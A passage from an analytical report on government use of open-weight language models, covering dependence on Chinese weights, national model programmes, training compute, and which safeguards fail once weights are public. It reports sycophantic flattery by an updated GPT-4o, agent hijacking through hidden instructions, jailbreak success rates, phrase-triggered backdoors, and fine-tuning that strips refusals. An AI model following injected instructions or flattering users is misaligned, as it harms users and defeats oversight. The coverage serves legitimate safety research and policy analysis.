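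Staffing is harder, because a state that hosts its own copy needs engineers to keep it running, work that the provider handles for a closed model. For example, according to vLLM's account of Kimi K3, the model's unusual design forced vLLM's developers to rebuild the part of their program that stores and reuses earlier text. At launch, the supporting software was so complicated that they offered it only in ready-made packages. But they published their work for free, so a ministry does not have to repeat it, and Hyperstack had a working service eleven minutes after starting the software.

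Running a downloaded model securely for thousands of civil servants is much harder than getting an answer out of it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that the weights come without the deployment systems, safety tools and compliance work that closed providers supply. It also reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each European vacancy in advanced AI engineering. That figure covers people who can develop leading models, and people who can operate one are probably easier to find.

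With the weights, a government can fine-tune a model on medical records or court files without sending them to a foreign company. It still has to collect good examples, which may be scarce for a small language, and fine-tuning needs more hardware than running the model. Training every parameter the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machines must also store corrections and running averages. For Kimi K3, that comes to about 45 terabytes, or some 320 H200s. Other methods leave the original parameters fixed and train a small number of new ones, which takes much closer to the amount of memory needed to run the model.

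Fine-tuning does not give the state the means to recreate the model. NVIDIA lists the size, collection methods and labelling methods of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed.

### How a held copy ages

A downloaded model does not degrade with age. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that others can in principle retrieve published weights and run them again years later, although an exact repeat may require the same software, settings and hardware. This is useful for a tax office that has to explain an old decision, since the provider of a closed model can replace it at any time. However, the downloaded model falls behind as other models improve.

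The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones. It gives many models the same tests, then estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using a statistical method from school examinations. In an April evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. Part of the difference may be because CAISI included unpublished tests, which developers cannot prepare their models for.

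If the frontier advances steadily, a downloaded model that was eight months behind at release is 16 months behind eight months later. So a ministry that downloaded V4 Pro in April 2026 and still runs it in December has roughly the best American capability of August 2025. Estimates of the starting lag vary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2, published in June, similar to an American model from the previous December. The Centre for Future Generations cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of about three months.

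An old model may still translate letters well, but age matters more in computer security because attackers can use newer models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers from the British and American governments had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work in June, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17, and the best American models reached 28.5. By the end of July, a state that relied on GLM-5.2 to look for holes in its networks would have been behind anyone using Kimi K3, which was also free to download.

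The state can download the newer model too, if someone publishes it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, 11 days after the model's debut, but nothing obliged it to. For now, Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish. Sharma describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to draw customers to its paid cloud, and mentions reports that Moonshot's API revenue tripled after it released Kimi K3. Either company could decide that a closed model would earn more, and Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the most advanced weights. Sharma thinks adopting countries are dependent because of "the next release they don't have". A state can keep training its old copy for local tasks, but few states have the computing power to catch up with a frontier that is a year or more ahead.

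### What adopters inherit from foreign models

A downloaded model also comes with weaknesses and political biases from its training. The most detailed public measurements of these in Chinese models come from CAISI, which is part of the US government, a rival of China. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the evaluation a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

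That evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests covered attacks on agents, which are models that act for a user, for instance by reading and answering email. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone hides malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, some sent phishing emails or handed over login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

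The political tests used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. NIST found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5% for V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI tested downloaded copies, so DeepSeek's online filters cannot explain the difference, and a ministry that downloaded V3.1 would get the same tendency.

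In November 2025, CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions and measured how many party talking points its answers agreed with. CAISI reports about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of figures are not comparable because the questions changed, but they suggest that the problem depends heavily on language, so it would matter more for schools in Singapore than for a ministry in Cairo. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capability.

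CAISI's position is a reason to look closely at what it chose to measure. For instance, the published summaries count Chinese official narratives but give no equivalent count for American ones. Yet CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026, it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 did fall to attacks that an automated system tailored to each model. It held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. Not every Chinese model, therefore, has the weakness that CAISI measured in DeepSeek.

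The GLM-5.2 comparison was also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers normally run around them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison is fair for a government choosing between an American service and its own copy of GLM-5.2, since the copy comes without those filters. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese developer trained its model less carefully.

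### Whether Chinese weights replace one dependence with another

The Centre for Future Generations warned the EU that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It wants European governments to use public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, to support European developers of open-weight models, but would let them buy closed models where those are clearly better. It puts France's Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems, so a state that avoids both gives up some quality.

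Sharma makes a more detailed case, comparing Chinese models with the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to developing countries. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit to build a national network, without requiring it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition, and it had to split the next one between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Removing such equipment is also expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

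In this comparison, free weights attract customers as cheap credit did for telecoms, and the supplier earns money and influence from the chips, cloud services and training around them. When Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI in 2025, the system was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, which suggests that Malaysia also depends on the United States. DeepSeek has since designed a model's number format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its V4 model running on the day of release. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, presumably on its own products.

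Sharma does not think the comparison works for the weights, since a supplier cannot embargo a file that the customer already has. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter is not yet tied to China. But switching could become expensive as fine-tuned versions, tools and engineers' experience accumulate around one family of models.

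The Centre for Future Generations is right that a dependence remains, but "substitutes" makes the two dependences sound more alike than they are. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy on a Malaysian server the way Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. They can withhold the next version, but the user would still have time to find another supplier.

Defenders of open weights reply that a government can also inspect and modify what it has downloaded. CAISI's work supports the claim about inspection. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and examined it on its own machines without asking Z.ai. Any government with the hardware and staff could repeat most of this work, though not the tests that used CAISI's private benchmarks. But a developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and no known method can reliably rule out such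 a backdoor. Huawei has faced the same suspicion for years, and Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for spying.

Modifying the weights also works, at least for known faults. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. An adopting state could retrain a model in the same way to remove political answers it dislikes. It would need to test the result in its own languages and repeat the work whenever it adopted a new version.

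David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness changes who holds power over AI, whichever country the model comes from. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and extend. But a few large companies own most of the computing power needed to train models and run them at scale. These companies also created the main programming tools, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Outsiders who build on a company's open model often become skilled in its tools and make improvements that it can add to its own products.

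The argument is about market power, so a government can accept it and still want a copy of a model for emergencies. It is a stronger objection if the government wants a lasting say in how the technology develops. The developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. This keeps them familiar with both families and makes it easier to leave either one, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on chip suppliers.

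## What state open-source programmes have produced

Governments were trying to stop depending on foreign suppliers for operating systems, office programs and email long before language models were available. A state can own this kind of software more completely than it can own a frontier model. Some of these projects have run long enough to judge.

### Earlier software programmes

Munich's LiMux project was the best-known attempt. In 2003 the city council decided to move about 14,000 municipal computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system. By the end of 2013, around 15,000 machines were running the city's own version of Linux. Staff complained about slow support, documents that other authorities could not open properly, and specialist programs that needed Windows. Dieter Reiter, who became mayor in 2014, was openly sceptical of the project. The city's consultants traced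 much of the trouble to an IT service scattered across many departments, which changing the operating system would not fix. The council still voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein is now trying something similar. In 2024 its government decided to replace Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice on about 30,000 computers, and in October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source email software. The email switch drew complaints, including from the courts. But the state is better placed than Munich was, because a public IT company that it shares with several other German states runs most of its systems. It also expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of about €9 million. The programme has not yet been through a change of government, and the next state election is due in 2027.

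Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the maintenance of open-source software. The federal government created it as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, months after a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, had exposed computers around the world to attack. Volunteers maintained Log4j, and few of the companies and ministries that relied on it had ever paid them. The agency contracts developers in any country to repair and document such components. It treats open-source software as shared infrastructure and does not try to build a German version of every component.

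Obtaining the software was the easy part in all three cases. Munich had a working system but could not make the suppliers of specialist programs support it, and new political leaders did not want to keep trying. A city has a better chance if it requires open formats in its purchasing contracts or pays for repairs every year. A state AI programme needs both, and it can fail in the same way after a successful launch.

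Weights are harder to maintain than software because nobody can find and correct the line that causes a fault. When Log4j's developers learned of the flaw, they could locate the faulty code, fix it and publish the correction. If a model mistranslates a legal term, its owner has to train it again and check that nothing else got worse, and a real improvement usually takes a new model that costs millions. An old office program with security updates still works as well for writing letters as it ever did, but users soon compare an old model with better ones.

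Switching to an open-weight model is easier than switching to open-source office software. Munich had to retrain thousands of people and convert their documents, but people who use a chatbot at work may not notice which model is behind it. The earlier programmes also never had to weigh a country's independence against the danger of what they published, because publishing software like LibreOffice doesn't give anyone a new way to attack a power grid.

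### How the Sovereign AI Index counts projects

The fullest list of state AI programmes is the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three authors, summarises its first edition in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026). That edition covered 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions up to January 2026. Fifty of the projects were language models, and developers disclosed how they built 40 of them: 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight model, and 4 both ways.

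The method behind these numbers is in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a memo on what qualifies. The index leaves out the United States and China, and a project elsewhere has to pass three tests:

- The government must have made a documented commitment, such as a law or contract, and contributed something material, such as money or computing time.
- The project must have an explicit aim of serving national security, the economy, or the country's culture and languages.
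- It must involve AI infrastructure, a model or a dataset of some substance. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

CNAS set these minimums low so that poorer countries would be included. It excludes governments that only buy access to a commercial API, and counts only projects that began or received new AI investment after 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch. A regional consortium counts as one entry, but a country with its own part in it may get a separate one.

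The result is a count of government efforts, with little information about how good or widely used the models are. A $300,000 fine-tuning project counts the same as a supercomputer. CNAS lists projects once a government formally commits to them, and warns that some may never materialise. When a project's budget is secret, CNAS researchers judge its scale from the hardware or the model size.

By June 2026 the index had 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Forty-one of the projects were new that year, and 80% of those were for computing infrastructure. Forty percent of the countries had only one project of any kind.

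CNAS also reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign ones. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the main page of CNAS's index, counts 21 from-scratch projects, more than double the figure at the end of 2024. Growth during 2026 is less clear, because the January data already had 17 from-scratch projects and 4 mixed ones. The number rose by four if the new total excludes mixed projects and did not change if it includes them. CNAS says about 40% of all model projects are now from scratch, but 21 of the roughly 63 it tracks is about a third.

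### Whose models governments build on

Most governments that want a national model adapt a foreign company's open-weight one. In Chavez's data, 14 of the 23 projects that started from an existing model used Meta's Llama. They include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Latam-GPT. A Chilean-led project developed Latam-GPT to counter linguistic bias and cultural gaps in other models, according to *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026). Six projects used models from France's Mistral, six used Google's Gemma, and five used Alibaba's Qwen. Some used more than one.

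No new project in the index had chosen Mistral since Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, although it is the obvious choice for a government that wants to avoid both the United States and China. Only Singapore's SEA-LION used Qwen before 2025, but one new project adopted it every quarter from then on. The most prominent was K2-Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data centre project in the Emirates. By June 2026, CNAS had found projects using Qwen in five countries. Kazakhstan's national model also had direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

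These governments tend to publish their models. Of the 50 model projects, 37 had released weights and another six had promised to. Eleven of the released models came with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. Only three projects were clearly closed: an internal system for Oman's government, an administrative pilot in Vietnam, and Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch.

The companies that supply the base models are becoming less willing to release them openly. Chavez reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Meta's safety reviews found that, before the company added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed its "high risk" threshold. If Meta keeps to this policy, 14 national projects will need another supplier for their next version. Alibaba has also hinted at a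 more closed approach to Qwen.

### Six programmes compared

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the best documented models trained from scratch. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the national supercomputing centre and published the data and code as well as the weights. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training on text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They removed pages from websites that had told AI companies not to collect them, including pages collected before the owners objected.

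OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. English, mathematics and computer code made up 80% of the training mix for its first official model, Prelude 9B, and the other languages shared the remaining 20%, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement. The project is meant to preserve Europe's linguistic diversity but still relies heavily on English, which has far more text to train on.

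South Korea runs a contest in which government-backed teams develop national models. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. The company bought its own NVIDIA chips for the model, and two government agencies gave grants.

India spreads its money more widely. It received 506 proposals for national models and had chosen 20 by August 2026, according to the ZDNet Korea report *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* (김, 2026). One went to Soket AI, a company with about 20 employees that had struggled to raise private money because investors preferred applications built on existing models. The government is providing $21 million, including $17.6 million of computing time and $1.6 million in cash, and will convert 60% of its support into shares. Soket published the weights of the resulting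 model, Eka-1, in December 2026.

Ukraine's national language model, Syaivo, is behind schedule even though it adapts a foreign model, Google's Gemma 4. The digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar are building it as a basis for public and private services, and had planned to finish by mid-November 2026. In August the minister, Oksana Ferchuk, moved the test version to the end of December and public access to January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*.

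The table also includes EuroLLM-22B, a separate European model that covers all the EU's official languages. "None listed" means the developer's announcement or CNAS's entry mentions no tests or users, though some may exist.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Starting point | Licence | Public support | Safety testing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | About 7.1 × 10²⁴ | From scratch | Apache 2.0 and a use policy | Federal universities and supercomputer | Benchmarks; manual tests of version 1 | Translation in Ticino |
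| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 519 billion, 33 billion active | About 2 × 10²⁴ | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Grants of undisclosed size | None listed | None listed |
| Eka-1 (India) | 26.3 billion | Roughly 2 × 10²⁴, estimated from cost | From scratch | Public weights | $21 million for the company | None listed | Aimed at defence, finance and cybersecurity |
| Prelude 9B (EU) | 9 billion | About 5.4 × 10²³ | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | EU co-funding | No safety training | Research |
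| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | 22 billion | At least 5.3 × 10²³ | From scratch | Open source | EU research programmes | Tests by the Apertus team | None listed |
| Syaivo (Ukraine) | Depends on the Gemma 4 version | Google's, plus further training | Gemma 4 | Not yet released | Digital ministry, with Kyivstar | Not yet released | None yet |

Apache 2.0 is a common software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material.

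### How much compute the models took

By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Prelude 9B took:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²³ operations

This training compute is about one-nineteenth of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties, and 1/185 of 10²⁶, a threshold some American rules have used to identify frontier models. OpenEuroLLM's more precise figures, 9.095 billion parameters and 1,192,093 training steps of about 8.39 million tokens each, barely change the estimate, giving 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The true figure is probably a little lower, because more than a billion of those parameters are a table for looking up word fragments, which takes hardly any arithmetic.

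A.X K1 has the most parameters of the six models, but only 33 billion are active, and it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the European threshold.

Apertus used more compute than A.X K1 with a seventh of the parameters, because all 70 billion of them work on every token. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for the first version, which learned from 15 trillion tokens. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page says the developers then trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and sound:

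6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That makes it the largest training run in the table. Its compute is about 7% of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 71% of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 7 trillion training tokens would take it over that threshold.

Soket has not said how many tokens it used, but the price of its chips allows a rough estimate of Eka-1's training compute. The Indian government is giving Soket 1,536 NVIDIA H100s for a year, or about 13.5 million chip-hours. This allocation is valued at $17.6 million, or about $1.31 per chip-hour. At that rate, the $2–3 million cost of Eka-1's final training would buy 1.5 to 2.3 million chip-hours. The Apertus run took about 6 million hours on chips of the same generation, which works out to about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. If Soket's chips did as well, training Eka-1 took between 1.7 and 2.6 × 10²⁴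 operations.

The same method works as a check on A.X K1. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days. At the Swiss rate, that gives 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure from the formula.

It also gives an idea of what these programmes could do next. Soket could reach about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations if it spent its whole year of computing time on one model. It plans a 120-billion-parameter model in early 2027 and one with more than a trillion parameters later that year, but it still has to raise the money for the larger one. OpenEuroLLM has more than 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). At the Swiss rate, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but some of the machines have older, slower chips, and the consortium is dividing the time among many experiments. It has since begun training a 32-billion-parameter model, which would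 need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations if trained on as many tokens as Prelude.

So a state programme may well use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2027. It would then have duties under European law if it offered the model in the EU, but that much compute would not make the model a frontier one. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model for anyone to download. That model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times as many as Apertus 1.5, and it is far behind the current frontier.

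Compute is also a poor way to compare models from different years. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Apertus 1.5 was trained on. Moonshot does not disclose the actual number of training tokens, which may be much higher. Even if the two training runs were similar in size, the models would differ in capability, because frontier companies have also improved their data, their designs and the reinforcement learning that follows the main training, and the formula does not measure these improvements.

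### How safe the state models are

Prelude is a base model, which means it continues text but has not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. OpenEuroLLM says that the model has had no safety filtering and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further work, and has promised a version that follows instructions. Releasing a small research model in this form is ordinary practice, and it helps scientists study what safety training changes.

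The Apertus developers tested their own model and several others with HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things such as chemical weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The scores are the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer, so lower is better. The human jailbreaks are tricks that people wrote to get around refusals.

| Model | Origin | All attempts | Direct requests | Human jailbreaks |
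|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | Saudi Arabia | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | EU | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Salamandra-7B | Spain | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Apertus-70B | Switzerland | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Minerva-7B | Italy | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |

State backing does not predict a model's HarmBench score, and scores vary about as widely among state-backed models as among company ones. The German model was more likely to help with harmful requests when asked directly than when someone tried to trick it. HarmBench measures whether a model goes along with a harmful request, not whether its answer would be useful, so a seven-billion-parameter model that agrees to explain a nerve agent may be counted as complying even if it gets the chemistry wrong.

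Apertus's weak result against jailbreaks was partly deliberate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reason that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so they did not pursue jailbreak resistance and left that to filters added by deployers. They put more effort into removing toxic text and personal information from the training data. They also tested the model manually on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and found nothing that justified delaying the release. The list of tests for version 1.5 includes WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make such weapons.

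The developers did identify one danger that depends less on being at the frontier. A model that writes well in hundreds of languages could help produce propaganda in languages that other models handle badly. Someone running a disinformation campaign in English gains nothing from Apertus, because better models are available. In a language with few speakers, a national model might be the best tool available, and the people most exposed to the campaign would be those the model was built for. The team also tested this risk by hand, but most of the other programmes have no comparable measurements.

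Users must share their email address and username before downloading Apertus 1.5. The Swiss AI Initiative advises them to download new weights every six months, partly so that they stop using versions trained on data that someone has asked to have removed.

### Who uses the models

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness, according to Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Downloads are a poor guide to use, because one person testing a model may download the same files many times, while a hospital that serves thousands of patients needs to download them only once.

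The best documented case is in the Swiss canton of Ticino, which fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents on its own machines. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is useful to the canton because it could not send the documents to a foreign service. However, Llama Scout is an open-weight model from 2025, so the comparison does not show how Apertus would perform against the best model Ticino could download now.

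Developers who publish weights also learn little about how people use them, which gives companies with a popular chatbot a large advantage. The Apertus team tried to reduce this advantage in September 2026 by partnering with Proton, a Swiss company whose assistant Lumo will pass on feedback that users choose to give, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports.

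National programmes have produced their clearest technical results in language. The Indian company Chariot, another state-backed team, launched a model in November 2026 that represents 12 Indian scripts with a shared alphabet of 350 letters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) says that this can cut the number of tokens in Indian text by up to 2.5 times compared with OpenAI's method. The figures come from an official statement. Fewer tokens make each answer cheaper to produce, which matters in a country that wants to offer public services in many languages. American companies could adopt the idea too, because Chariot published it.

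No government has yet moved most of its offices onto a national model and then had to keep them there, so none of these programmes is comparable to LiMux. Ticino's translator, for example, is a single application. These programmes will face a harder test when the first version of a model is out of date and a finance ministry has to decide whether to pay for the next.

### States' own models or companies' releases

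The models that states have trained from scratch add little to the dangers that frontier safety controls are meant to limit. CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. A criminal seeking help with a cyberattack would download Kimi K3 before Apertus. If governments wanted only models like these, they could have them without much conflict with limits on the most capable systems.

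The tension comes mainly from what states want from companies. Most national projects with a known base began with a model that Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba had decided to publish, and their sponsors need those companies to keep publishing better ones. Meta tested Muse Spark, found dangerous capabilities and kept the weights, as one would hope from a safety point of view. But that decision also prevented the teams behind TAIDE and Latam-GPT from building the natural next versions of their models. A law requiring every company to make such decisions would affect many more national projects.

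How serious this is depends on which uses need a frontier model. Ticino's translator does not need one, but a national cyber defence agency may need a model close to the best its attackers can get.

States' own models may matter more in future, because a few governments want models that are more than adequate. According to Chavez, Japan, India, Germany and South Korea all have from-scratch projects aimed at the frontier. 김 reports that Canada announced in October 2026 that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere. At roughly C$1.6 to the euro, that is about €1 billion, or some 27 times OpenEuroLLM's budget. That much money makes the computing power for a frontier model affordable, though it does not guarantee that one will result.

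Controls on company releases could push more governments to train and publish their own models. Chavez expects that if Meta and Alibaba publish less, some countries will decide that training their own model is more reliable, and that those who publish the result will give everyone else more models to use. A rule that kept a few companies' weights private might, after some years, lead to a larger number of state-backed developers who publish by default. This is still a forecast, and most of those developers may be unable to afford to catch up.

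## Which safeguards stop working once weights are public

Most national projects start from weights that a company has published. By publishing them, the company loses much of its control over how people use the model, though how much it loses varies by safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it works on a closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model has learned to decline harmful requests | Come with the download, but users can train them away |
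| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous questions or answers | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account checks | The provider verifies customers and bans some of them | Do not apply to people who download the weights |
| Usage monitoring | The provider looks for signs of misuse | Lost, unless a hosting company does it |
| Patches | The provider corrects a fault for every user at once | Each user decides whether to install a new version |
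| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Download sites can delete the files, but existing copies keep working |
| Filtered training data | The model never learned some dangerous material | Survives best, though users can supply the material themselves |

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer patch or withdraw every copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people download more than three million times a month.

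Some monitoring is possible when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that these hosts know which models they run, so developers may be able to arrange it with them. This could catch careless misuse, but anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can rent ordinary servers or use their own.

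Safeguards on closed models fail too. Fable 5 was jailbroken, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But the provider of a closed model can respond to a failure. Anthropic had a new classifier running on every copy of Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order.

### Trained refusals

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves in place what it learned earlier from trillions of words of text. A model that declines to discuss a pathogen usually still has the information, and a fairly small amount of further training can bring it out. Casper and colleagues report that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its court records could therefore damage the safeguards by accident, and should retest them afterwards.

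People who don't know how to remove a model's refusals can download a version with them already removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, counts thousands of such versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added such defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, searching through 40 settings for each, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its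 abilities is not very dangerous.

Each of the 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, although the team also tested some with 32 and 70 billion. The results show that developers should not rely on refusals to stop a determined user, though the score does not measure whether an answer would work in a laboratory.

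The inventors of these defences have often tested them too gently. According to Hossain and colleagues, research papers commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers have broken the best defences in several hundred steps. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past recent defences without fine-tuning, using well-known simpler methods that raised the share of successful attacks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and test.

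Some leading open-weight models rarely refuse hacking tasks, so users have few refusals to remove. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the abilities of two Chinese models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers then asked again. In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

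### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer learns little about how dangerous its release would be by testing it with them in place. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a similar model from scratch.

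The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and taught it to search the web better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

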